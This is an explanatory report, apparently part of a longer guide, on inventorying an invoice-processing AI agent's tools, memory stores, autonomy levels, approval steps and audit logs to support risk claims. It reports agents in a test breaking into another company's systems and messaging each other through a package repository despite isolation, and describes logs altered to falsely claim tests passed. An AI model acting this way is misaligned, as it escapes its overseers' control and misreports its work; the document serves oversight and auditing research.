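The clearest case of unplanned shared storage is the July 2026 OpenAI test from which models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

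The agents communicated through a package repository, from which they were allowed to install software. METR understands that the repository was not explicitly designed to isolate its users from each other, and the permissions needed to install a package were enough to leave a message. An inventory that listed the repository only as a source of software would not have shown that agents could use it to communicate.

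Sharing storage also weakened the limits on individual agents. One agent handed its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. METR concludes that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so a test of one isolated agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy on 6 July, which it says erased the earlier messages. The agents could still write to the repository, and by 8 July they were leaving new messages. METR also found that the agents used other message boards, and its data did not capture all of their communication.

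Shared storage can leak information even when every agent works as intended. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred methods in a common knowledge base. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished research.

### The marker test

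To find out where text can travel, a tester plants a harmless marker in one session and looks for it elsewhere:

1. Make a marker from a long random code and an invented fact in ordinary words, such as the preferred delivery day of a supplier that doesn't exist.
2. Search for both parts before planting anything, to confirm that neither is already there.
3. Plant a different marker through each way in, such as an email, the notes tool and a file in the container, then end the session.
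4. Look for the markers in several new sessions, from other instances, under other users' accounts and through other agents. Search the stores directly too, and log the model's full input, because a model can receive a marker without mentioning it.
5. Delete the markers by the company's normal procedure, and wait for any overnight backups and summaries to run.
6. Repeat the fourth step.

The deletion result means little unless the tester found the marker before the deletion. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) also uses an otherwise identical agent that never saw the secret as a control. This control matters most for the invented fact, because a model could guess a delivery day.

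The marker needs both parts because a summary can drop a random code and keep the meaning of the text around it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted codes in chat histories and tried to get an agent to reveal them. With one model, they recovered the code in 73% of attempts when the agent's memory held the user's full messages. When the memory held only key facts, they recovered it in 29%, but the agent's accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%. A tester who planted only codes might see them disappear and wrongly conclude that a supplier's false instruction would disappear too.

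### What a negative result leaves open

Finding a marker in the wrong place proves that a route exists, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that none does, particularly after a deletion. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that deletion often removes one representation of a record but leaves the summaries and search indexes made from it.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 cases. With one model, the summaries revealed the code in about 21% of cases, whether or not the researchers had deleted the original message. Every method that also cleaned the summaries brought the measured rate to zero. But if the true recovery rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a true rate of about 5.8% would still produce no recoveries in 50 attempts 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean attempts, and the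 result applies only to the kinds of marker and the places tested.

Saleh and colleagues recovered deleted secrets in about two thirds of cases, probably in part because their summaries copied the original text word for word. They also ran a version in which searching the store for the complete secret would have found nothing, because only its parts remained, in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three small models still rebuilt the exact secret in 62% to 99% of cases.

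Asking the agent can also be misleading. *MemCut* (2026) reports that after researchers deleted the passage in which a user disclosed a fact, ordinary retrieval recovered the fact 12 to 50 percentage points less often. Yet 85% to 99% of the facts remained recoverable from related entries still in the store. Information can also spread after the agent first stores it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, later sessions sometimes retrieved the false instruction from memory. In 18% to 40% of those sessions, depending on the memory system, at least one copy was created after the session that first stored the instruction.

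One remedy is to record the sources of each summary, so that deleting a source also deletes everything made from it. The amount of memory lost depends on how much each summary covers. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which forgetting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, but only 3.8% when each covered four turns.

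The marker test also can't reveal a store that the tester didn't think to check, or one that an agent would find only by searching. As with the network probes, the company therefore needs the access settings as well as the test results.

### The invoice agent's memory row

The hypothetical invoice agent has no saved skills, but it has seven places where text can persist.

| Store | Who can write | Who can read | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it | Marker test |
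|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session text | Agent's program; anyone whose text a tool returns | Model and vendor | One session; vendor keeps logs for 30 days | Agent team; vendor for its logs | Not found in a new session; vendor confirms log deletion in writing |
| Vendor's memory feature | Nobody; it is off | Nobody | Not applicable | Vendor | Not found under the same account |
| Notes | Agent, from any text it reads | Every instance; backup program; reporting agent | No limit | Agent team | **Found in the reporting agent's draft; still in the backup after deletion** |
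| Container files | Python programs | Programs in the same container | One session | IT department | Not found in a new container |
| Shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Agent and office staff | Seven years | Mailbox administrator | Found in later sessions, as expected; gone after the administrator emptied the deleted-items folder |
| Accounting database | Office staff | Agent and office staff | Ten years | Database administrator | Agent could not write a marker |
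| Package mirror | IT department | Every container | Until the IT department removes a package | IT department | One instance could not see another's activity |

Every night, a backup program copies the notes to a shared drive. A reporting agent reads that drive and emails a weekly summary to the company's outside accountants, with no clerk involved. Anything in the notes can therefore leave the company without approval, which contradicts the claim. The network probes missed this route because they tested only connections that the agent's machine opens, and the backup program connects to that machine from elsewhere.

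The notes can also misdirect payments. Suppose a supplier's email on Monday gives a false account number for all future invoices, and the agent saves it in its notes. Lin and colleagues mention tests in which agents' notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had, so "the supplier says its account has changed" might become "the account has changed". On Friday, the agent reads the note in a new session, without the email, and drafts a payment to the false account.

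The clerk can catch this by comparing the draft with the supplier record, which the agent can't change. The payment part of the claim still holds, because no money moves without approval. But the note can cause a wrong draft for every later invoice from that supplier. If the clerk has a 95% chance of catching each wrong draft, independently of the others, and nobody traces the error to the note, the chance of catching all of the next 20 wrong drafts is about 36%.

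The company should block the reporting agent's access to the notes and delete the copies already on the shared drive. The agent's program should take account numbers only from the database. The company could also replace the free-text notes with a few fixed fields, such as a supplier's number and the format of its invoice numbers, each with a link to the email it came from. Clearing the notes after every session would be simpler, but the agent would have to work out each supplier's odd numbering every time.

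## Establishing how far the system acts without a person

Once the company has revoked the stray token and closed the other routes around the clerk, the payment part of its claim depends on the approval step. The inventory therefore has to record the agent's autonomy level, which is how far it acts without a person directing or approving each step. "There is a human in the loop" is too vague, because it could describe a clerk who checks every payment or a manager who skims a monthly report.

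### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels by the role left for the user. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical invoice agent at each level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Example |
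|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help from the agent on request | The clerk drafts payments and asks the agent to find the matching orders |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk handles disputed invoices while the agent handles routine ones |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, but may be unable to take over | The agent asks how to treat a supplier's odd numbering, then carries on |
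| 4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs a sign-off | The agent prepares every payment, and the clerk approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent pays suppliers by itself |

The company's agent is at level 4. Developers can run the same agent, with the same model and tools, at any of the five levels. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with only a calculator could run unsupervised all day, while a far more capable one could stop for advice at every step.

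The "user" in this scheme may be another AI agent, so a level 4 rating doesn't establish that a person approves anything. Feng and colleagues also warn that levels 4 and 5 can carry similar risks if the only difference between them is one easy approval.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses another scale, based on what happens before a consequential action. At A0 the system only observes, and at A1 it can recommend or propose. At A2 it needs approval from a human or an equivalent outside confirmation. At A3 it acts alone within set limits, and at A4 it can also delegate to other agents. This scale is easier to apply to individual actions, as a risk claim requires. The invoice agent is at A2 for payments and A3 for running Python programs.

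### What a single level leaves out

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help scientists run large computations. Its default setting, "approve", lets an agent change files in the user's own project without asking. The agent must ask before making changes elsewhere or submitting a computation, and it asks about submissions even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands. An inventory that recorded only the setting's name would omit these rules.

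A system's level of autonomy can also depend on which decisions an assessor counts. In a study of coding sessions, Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but 20% of those on how to do it.

The inventory needs separate entries for the settings that a level summarises. For the invoice agent, they might be as follows.

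| Question | Answer | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions wait for a person? | Payments only; mail searches, database queries, Python programs and notes take effect at once | Agent team, bank |
| What does the clerk see? | Payee, account number, amount and reference text | IT department |
| Can a draft change after approval? | No, the bank rejects edits | Bank |
| Who can switch approval off? | The office manager, to cover the clerk's holidays | IT department |
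| How long can a run last? | 30 minutes, after which the host machine ends it | IT department |
| How many copies can run at once? | Three | IT department |
| Who can stop the agent? | The IT department, in office hours | IT department |

The holiday setting is the weak point. If the office manager uses it, the agent's payments go out with no clerk involved. The company's claim is then no longer true, but anyone relying on it might not find out for weeks. Training a second clerk and removing the setting would be safer.

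The limits on run length and copies determine how much the agent can do before anybody notices a problem, and how many requests can reach the clerk. The last row shows that nobody can stop the agent at night. This is tolerable for payments, since drafts wait at the bank until morning, but a Python program that starts deleting files at midnight could finish before anyone arrives.

### The designed level and the level in use

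These settings describe the level the company designed, but people may use the agent quite differently. The best public evidence of this is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every Claude Code action in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The default at the time was to require approval for each action, so these users had raised the autonomy level themselves.

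Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but a clerk may be too late to stop a payment that the bank has already sent.

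In the same study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The median is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent might work unattended.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are less certain, because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic can't see what happens in a customer's own systems. A person may review the result later, or an apparent payment may be simulated.

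By August, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules let any Python program run, which in practice allows almost anything.

The August announcement also changed the designed level. From 14 August, an automated check, instead of the user, would by default review each action in new sessions on several plans. Users who had set their own default kept it. If a company hadn't set one and its July inventory recorded "the user approves each action", that entry would have been outdated by the end of the summer, even though the company had changed nothing.

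Surveys are less useful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, half of whom regularly used Claude Code. It asked what permissions they gave AI systems and how they reviewed the work, but its May write-up covers productivity and doesn't analyse those answers. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People can also misjudge their own use of AI. In an earlier METR study, participants overestimated its effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. A company that wants to know how its staff supervise an agent should check the approval logs before asking them.

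### Estimating autonomy from code

Logs exist only after an agent has run. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose estimating autonomy without running the agent, by reading the code that connects the model to its tools and users. They tested the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents.

Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact: what actions the agent can take and in what environment. The other three concern oversight: how the program controls exchanges between agents, when it consults a human, and what people can observe.

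Many of the scores come from specific settings. For example, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", where the agent asks for input after every step, "terminate", where it continues until someone tells it to stop, or "never", where it doesn't wait for anyone. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on this attribute.

The method doesn't require anyone to build a test environment, pay for runs or risk the agent doing damage. With some automation, it could cover thousands of projects. The researchers agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human input, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions was only 0.30, perhaps because developers can add tools that the framework's own settings don't reveal.

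The code can still be misleading about how much people are involved. Cihon and colleagues note that an agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if its developer configured an automatic reply. An agent that talks to a person can also run helper agents that don't. The code also doesn't show how people respond to requests, which Feng and colleagues consider crucial for determining the user's role.

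The method would misjudge the invoice agent, whose code has no approval step and simply sends a draft to the bank before moving on to the next invoice. The approval service and the bank's settings hold every payment until a clerk approves it, but a reviewer who read only the agent's code would give it the highest autonomy score for human input. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the agent's code did include an approval step, the reviewer might be reassured and miss a Python program that could reach the bank another way.

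Feng and colleagues suggest testing the agent by running it, first with no user and then with more user involvement each round until it succeeds at its tasks. The resulting level partly reflects capability, since a weaker agent needs more help, but the first round is useful for an inventory. For that round, the company could leave the approval screen unattended, have the agent draft a one-cent payment to the company's own account, and check whether the payment goes through.

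### A button, a record and an authorisation

When somebody reports that "the clerk approved it", they may be describing any of three arrangements, which give very different protection.

- An approval button pauses a program until somebody clicks. The program enforces the pause, so anyone who can change the program or go around it can avoid the pause.
- A recorded confirmation is a log entry showing that somebody clicked. It helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't block anything, and it may not show what the person saw.
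- An enforced authorisation is a condition set by the service that performs the action. The bank, for example, would refuse to release a payment without the clerk's valid approval of that exact payment.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design of the last kind. When an agent requests an action, a gateway that the agent cannot reach stores the request and displays it to the approver. The approver's phone signs a hash of the request, and the gateway then carries out only the stored version. The agent therefore can't show the approver one payment and send another. The separate phone may not be essential, since it had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same machine in the paper's experiments.

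*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies similar rules to customer-service agents. A component separate from the agent writes the confirmation message, and only an exact "CONFIRM" counts as approval. A customer who answers a question about why she wants to cancel an order hasn't authorised the cancellation. Each confirmation allows the action to run once, and only if it hasn't changed.

The bank only partly enforces the invoice agent's approval step, because it releases money whenever the approval service sends a request and has no way to check whether a clerk approved the payment. If the bank also required a signature from a key that only the clerk controls, a stray token for editing the service would no longer be enough to release a payment. The clerk would need to see the payment details on a screen that the approval service can't alter, because an edited service could otherwise show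 her false details and get her to sign the wrong payment.

### Inattention and bounded batches

A common objection to approval requirements is that people stop reading if they have to approve everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

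Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to support making the check the default, and the testers had less to lose than they would in their own projects. Willison accepts that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour, but he points out that the check missed 11%.

Other research also finds that people approve things they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions as they came up let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were shown (40%). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt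 to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script.

A long run of approvals does not show that the agent no longer needs them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

One reply to the objection is to have agents ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more dangerous actions.

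Approving actions too broadly in advance can let more overreach through. In the study of overreaching actions, people who wrote permission rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The groups were small (16 and 34 people), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 40 points.

A rule covers future cases its author hasn't seen, whereas a batch can be a list of specific payments. For a batch to satisfy the company's rule, the clerk must see all four details of every payment in it. The batch should also have a maximum total and an expiry time, and the bank should release each listed payment only once and only if it hasn't changed.

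### Two hundred payments a day

Suppose the clerk receives 200 payment requests a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or about 67 minutes in total. If she compares all four details with the invoice and the supplier record, she has five seconds for each detail.

Approving some payments as a batch would let her divide the time differently. Suppose 170 of the payments match an order exactly and go to an account the company has paid before. She could spend 10 minutes on that batch, leaving almost two minutes for each of the other 30. But she would spend only about 3.5 seconds on each payment in the batch, and one click could release the money for all 170. The program that sorts the payments would also become part of the approval step, so the agent must not be able to change it or the records it uses.

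With either arrangement, an enforced approval requirement ensures that no payment leaves without a clerk's action, however busy the day is. The records can also show that the screen displayed the four details, but not that the clerk read them or would have noticed a false account number.

If the approval log shows that the clerk gets through 200 separate requests in 15 minutes, she is spending an average of 4.5 seconds on each, and the agent is working close to level 5 whatever its settings. A month without a rejection is harder to interpret, because the agent may have made no mistakes or the clerk may have missed them.

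To find out, the company can plant false drafts that the bank will never pay and count how many she catches. She would have to catch 59 in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Some of the false drafts should come late in the day, since Anthropic's testers did worse as they went through more prompts. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the company planted.

The company should also cap the number of drafts the agent can submit each day, because someone who hijacked the agent could hide a fraudulent payment among hundreds of ordinary ones. In Pollishetty and Cargill's experiments, flooding the approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against one defence, although they used a model of a human approver instead of real people. Rejected drafts need a limit too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after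 a refusal, so a payment the clerk rejects could return later as two smaller ones.

Approval "cannot stop effects that policy already allows" (Pollishetty and Cargill), however carefully the clerk works. The part of the claim about data still depends on the network rules and on who can read the agent's notes.

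## Checking the inventory against the running system

The inventory now lists the invoice agent's tools, credentials, network connections, stores and approval settings, but the entries rest on very different evidence. A tester watched for codes arriving from the container, while the only evidence that the vendor deletes its logs is a letter from the vendor. Anyone relying on the risk claim needs to know how far to trust each entry and whether the inventory still matches the running system.

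### Seven kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's word | What somebody intended or believes | Whether it is true |
| Configuration file | Which settings somebody wrote down | Whether the running system uses them |
| Configuration as enforced | Which rules the firewall, database or bank has loaded | Whether the rules work, and whether anything gets around them |
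| Probe | Whether one route was open from one instance at one time | Every route and instance that nobody tried |
| Run record | What the agent's own program logged during real work | Anything the program left out or got wrong |
| Independent record | What passed through a component outside the operating team's control | Anything that went another way |
| Attestation | Which software and settings a particular machine had loaded | Whether they are safe, and what happened after loading |

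The order is only approximate. Run records rank above probes because they cover real work, including instances a tester has forgotten about. But a probe is better evidence that a particular route is closed, since the agent may never have tried that route in the recorded runs.

The ranking matters mainly for supporting a claim, since weak evidence can be enough to contradict one. If a programmer mentions that the agent emails suppliers, the reviewer can confirm it in a minute and needs no further evidence.

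A tool manifest is only a configuration file. *AgentKernel*, a 2026 design for an operating system for agents, lists how to validate manifests against what tools really do as an open problem. Run records also have to cover the whole run because, as Liu, Guo and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, an agent can return a correct answer after opening files it had no permission to use.

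### How attestation works

When an administrator exports a machine's settings, the reviewer has to trust that he exported them from the right machine and didn't edit them. Attestation replaces some of that trust with a signature made by the machine's hardware. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, divides the work among an attester, which produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which checks the evidence, and a relying party, which decides what to do with the result. For the machine that runs the invoice agent, the steps could be these:

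1. As the machine starts, a protected part of its hardware computes a hash of the software and settings it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends the machine a new random number.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that never leaves it. The manufacturer vouches for the key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with the one it expects from the approved software.
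5. The relying party, which might be the bank, decides whether to accept requests from this machine.

The random number prevents someone from recording a good answer and sending it again after changing the software.

Sokolov (2026) tested this on an emulated security chip in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The verifier accepted an unaltered machine and rejected one whose model measurement had changed. It also rejected an old answer that was sent again, and a forged record of the agent's action, which failed because the chip's signature covered a hash of the genuine record. The experiment tested the procedure using a placeholder value instead of a model, and it did not test the security of any real machine.

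### Attesting a real agent

People who use someone else's agent can't see whether its advertised safety filter is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets them check. It loads an open-source filter into an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud, measures it, and then loads an OpenClaw agent behind it. For each response, the environment signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the agent's response.

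The researchers altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. Generating a response took 25% to 38% longer with the isolated environment than without it, and the machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

The signature proves that the filter ran, but not that the agent is safe. In the researchers' own tests, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. The measurement also excludes the agent, so that its developer can keep it private. If a flaw let the agent run commands inside the environment, the agent might bypass the filter without changing the measurement.

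An inventory depends more on network and file rules than on a content filter. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that enforces those rules from outside the agent's environment. The agent runs in one virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A second virtual machine handles all the agent's network and file requests and checks them against the user's policies. The agent has only fake credentials, which the second machine replaces with real ones in requests to approved sites.

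The attestation covers the second machine's software and shows that the agent's machine can share memory only with the second machine. The second machine also records its policies and the agent's actions in a ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, and that runs on another company's servers. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has stored a record of it. If an attacker later takes over the second machine, the earlier evidence survives, except for the last few seconds of some activity other than these connections.

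No commercial processor had the necessary features when Abdollahi and colleagues built the prototype, so they tested it on emulated hardware. They also exclude physical attacks and the misuse of services that the policy allows. The second exclusion would have mattered for the invoice agent, because under its original network rules the attestation would have passed even though the agent could upload the customer list to the code-hosting site.

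A model run by a vendor is also hard to verify. The system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) measures an agent's code, model and prompts together, but it runs the model on its own protected hardware. The invoice agent rents its model through a vendor's API. Attesting that model would require changes to the vendor's software, which *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers infeasible for most large services. The company could attest its own machines, but it would still have to trust the vendor about which model answered.

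A reviewer should also ask who produces the measurement. In the simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the "attestation" step compares the model, tools and prompt with approved values inside the same process and signs nothing. In a real deployment, a check like that would rely on the program's own report about itself. Even genuine attestation shifts trust to the hardware maker and the verifier, as Sokolov acknowledges.

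### One claim in five states of evidence

An argument about whether somebody approved a particular email has to be settled with run records and independent records, not attestation. Zhao and colleagues use an invented case to show how the verdict changes with the records available.

A firm has a document agent that emails files. The firm's claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve each email before it is sent, and the approval must include the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent, the authorisation server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that delivers the emails each keep a separate log.

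In state A, the auditor has only the tool manifest and the approval settings. The settings include an approval step but no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

In state B, the auditor has all three logs for one email. The server recorded that a person approved the recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in March.

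State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface logged that the user confirmed it, but the authorisation server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no approval. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The server's log proves only that the required approval never existed, not that the user wanted to stop the email.

In state D, the agent's log entry for another email doesn't name an approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have contained an approval, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.

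In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains a hash of the previous one), and every signature and hash is correct. The log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account, and no approval matches the fourth. A person may have sent it using the same account, so this verdict is also undecidable. If the agent had its own account, the auditor could probably have determined whether the agent sent the fourth email.

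### Three conditions, and why they are necessary

Zhao and colleagues draw three conditions from the case for supporting a claim about what an agent did:

- **Coverage:** there must be evidence that no action went unrecorded, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through.
- **Authorisation:** the records must show that a person approved this action with these details, including the recipient. A logged click is not enough.
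- **Completeness as well as integrity:** a signature or hash chain can show that nobody changed the entries, but not that the log contains every action.

The proof uses two possible histories of March that leave exactly the same records. The agent obeyed the policy in one and broke it in the other. An auditor who sees only those records has to give both histories the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent broke the policy and "contradicted" would be wrong if it obeyed.

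Each condition follows from constructing such a pair. If the auditor has only the agent's log, any history in which the agent obeyed the policy can be paired with one that adds an unapproved email the agent left out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so it can never support the claim on its own. Signing the log doesn't help, because the entries that were logged still have valid signatures. For authorisation, the second history is one in which nobody approved the recipient, a detail the independent records never included.

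The proof assumes that the independent logs are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect gateway log misses any emails that bypass the gateway.

To check an inventory, a reviewer has to search the containers as well as read the manifests and firewall rules. Suppose two deployments have identical manifests and rules, but a programmer has left a working bank token in a container in one of them. A reviewer who reads only the manifests and rules can't tell the deployments apart, so she can't support a claim about what either one permits the model to do.

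The authorisation condition is often the hardest to meet because many logs omit the necessary details. Zhao and colleagues note that a draft IETF standard on agent identity requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require them to include its recipient. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes giving each high-risk action its own random identifier. Every source that must approve the action signs that identifier, along with the facts it checked and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse the approval for another action. The signature shows only who signed, so the signed facts could still be false.

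The invoice agent doesn't yet meet this condition. The programmer who maintains the agent also maintains the approval service, so the service's log isn't an independent record. The bank's log is independent, but it can't show a clerk's approval until the bank checks the clerk's own signature on all four payment details.

### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far an agent's own log can be trusted. They first had a language model read the code of 16 frameworks for building agents. It found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the agent's own program, and a model from another vendor found none either.

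For the main test, the researchers modified aider, an open-source coding agent, to write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that the agent had run the tests and they had all passed. The researchers also added a hash chain to aider's log.

The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it flagged none of the omissions or fabrications. A hash chain is designed to detect changes to an entry after the program has written it, and these entries were false from the start.

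The researchers kept a second log outside the agent's program. It recorded all traffic between the program and the model, every process the program started, and every file it changed. They compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the agent's log as a fabrication. The comparison flagged all 28.

Dai and colleagues describe this as their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs with another vendor's model. They then made 66 altered copies of the logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and flagged no unaltered log as containing a fabrication.

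It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, had saved incomplete logs in 19 of its 28 runs. When the model requested several tools at once, the program rejected the request and recorded neither the request nor the rejection.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Three language models and a panel of people checked a separate set of logs for alterations. The best model caught about half of the altered logs, and the human panel caught 37%. Another model caught more, but it also labeled 42% of the genuine logs as altered.

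If the agent's program gives the model a false test result, the outside log of model traffic records the same false result. In 11 runs where the researchers arranged this, only the record of processes revealed the deception, by showing that the test had failed. Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it. To check, the researchers retrieved the model vendor's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and every copy matched the log.

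The results come from short coding tasks, and an invoice agent may fail in other ways. But the company using the agent could make the same comparison with logs that others already keep, including the bank's list of payments, the firewall's list of connections and the vendor's copies of model calls. The vendor deletes its copies after 30 days, so the company would have to check them at least monthly.

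### Why sampling runs is not enough

Suppose a tester probes 300 randomly chosen instances of the invoice agent and finds no open route. The arithmetic used for the marker test gives her 95% confidence that at most about 1% of instances are open. If the company starts 2,000 instances in three months, as many as 20 could still be open, so the result is weak support for a claim that the agent cannot do something.

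Looking for harmful outcomes is much less effective. Anthropic's July review found that models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The chance that a random sample of 300 runs would include at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)³⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3%.

Reviewers would have had to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, to have a 95% chance of including one that contained the attack, and they would also have had to recognise it.

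One test connection from each setup would have revealed the open network regardless of how many runs had used that setup, so checking the shared configuration is better than sampling outcomes.

If all 300 instances start from the same software and settings, a mistake in those settings affects every one of them, so probing all 300 reveals little more than probing one. The tester should therefore compare the fingerprints of all running instances, group those that match, and probe at least one from each group. A random sample is still useful for finding faults that the fingerprints don't cover.

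### Checking the invoice agent

The company has now revoked the stray token, closed the open network routes, cut off the reporting agent's access to the notes and removed the office manager's holiday setting. It wants to issue a new claim. The checks start with fingerprints, because later results are useless if they describe a different version. Quick checks that could contradict the claim come next. Comparing logs comes late because it requires several weeks of records from real work.

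| Order | Check | What a failure looks like | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare the fingerprints of the software, tool entries and settings with the inventory, for every running instance | One instance still has last month's settings | Shut it down, or give it its own inventory |
| 2 | Export the enforced rules from the firewall, database, mailbox and bank | The bank's export shows that the agent's credential can release money | Contradicted |
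| 3 | Search the container and host machine for credentials | A token turns up that no row mentions | Undecidable until its issuer, and every service that accepts it, confirm what it can do |
| 4 | Repeat the network, memory and payment probes in a fresh instance from each group | A test code reaches the tester's server, or a one-cent payment goes through with nobody at the approval screen | Contradicted |
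| 5 | Compare the agent's log with the bank's, firewall's and vendor's logs, in both directions | The firewall recorded a connection that the agent's log omits | Contradicted if the agent sent data that the rule forbids; otherwise the agent's log is unreliable |
| 6 | Match every payment the bank released with a clerk's approval of the same four details | A payment has no matching approval | Contradicted if the agent drafted it and the approval log is independent and complete; otherwise undecidable |
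| 7 | Attest the company's own machines, if the hardware allows it | The measurement differs from the approved one, or the random number is old | Stop relying on that machine until somebody explains the difference |

Some failures come from the check itself, such as when the tester's server is down during the probes. An export can also fail without showing an error. A firewall report with no rules may mean that the firewall has none, or that the account used for the export couldn't read them.

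Contradictions found in the first four checks cause little trouble, because the company can fix the fault and repeat the checks before the new claim begins. If the fifth or sixth check finds one, the agent may already have sent out data or money, so the company has to investigate what happened as well as close the route.

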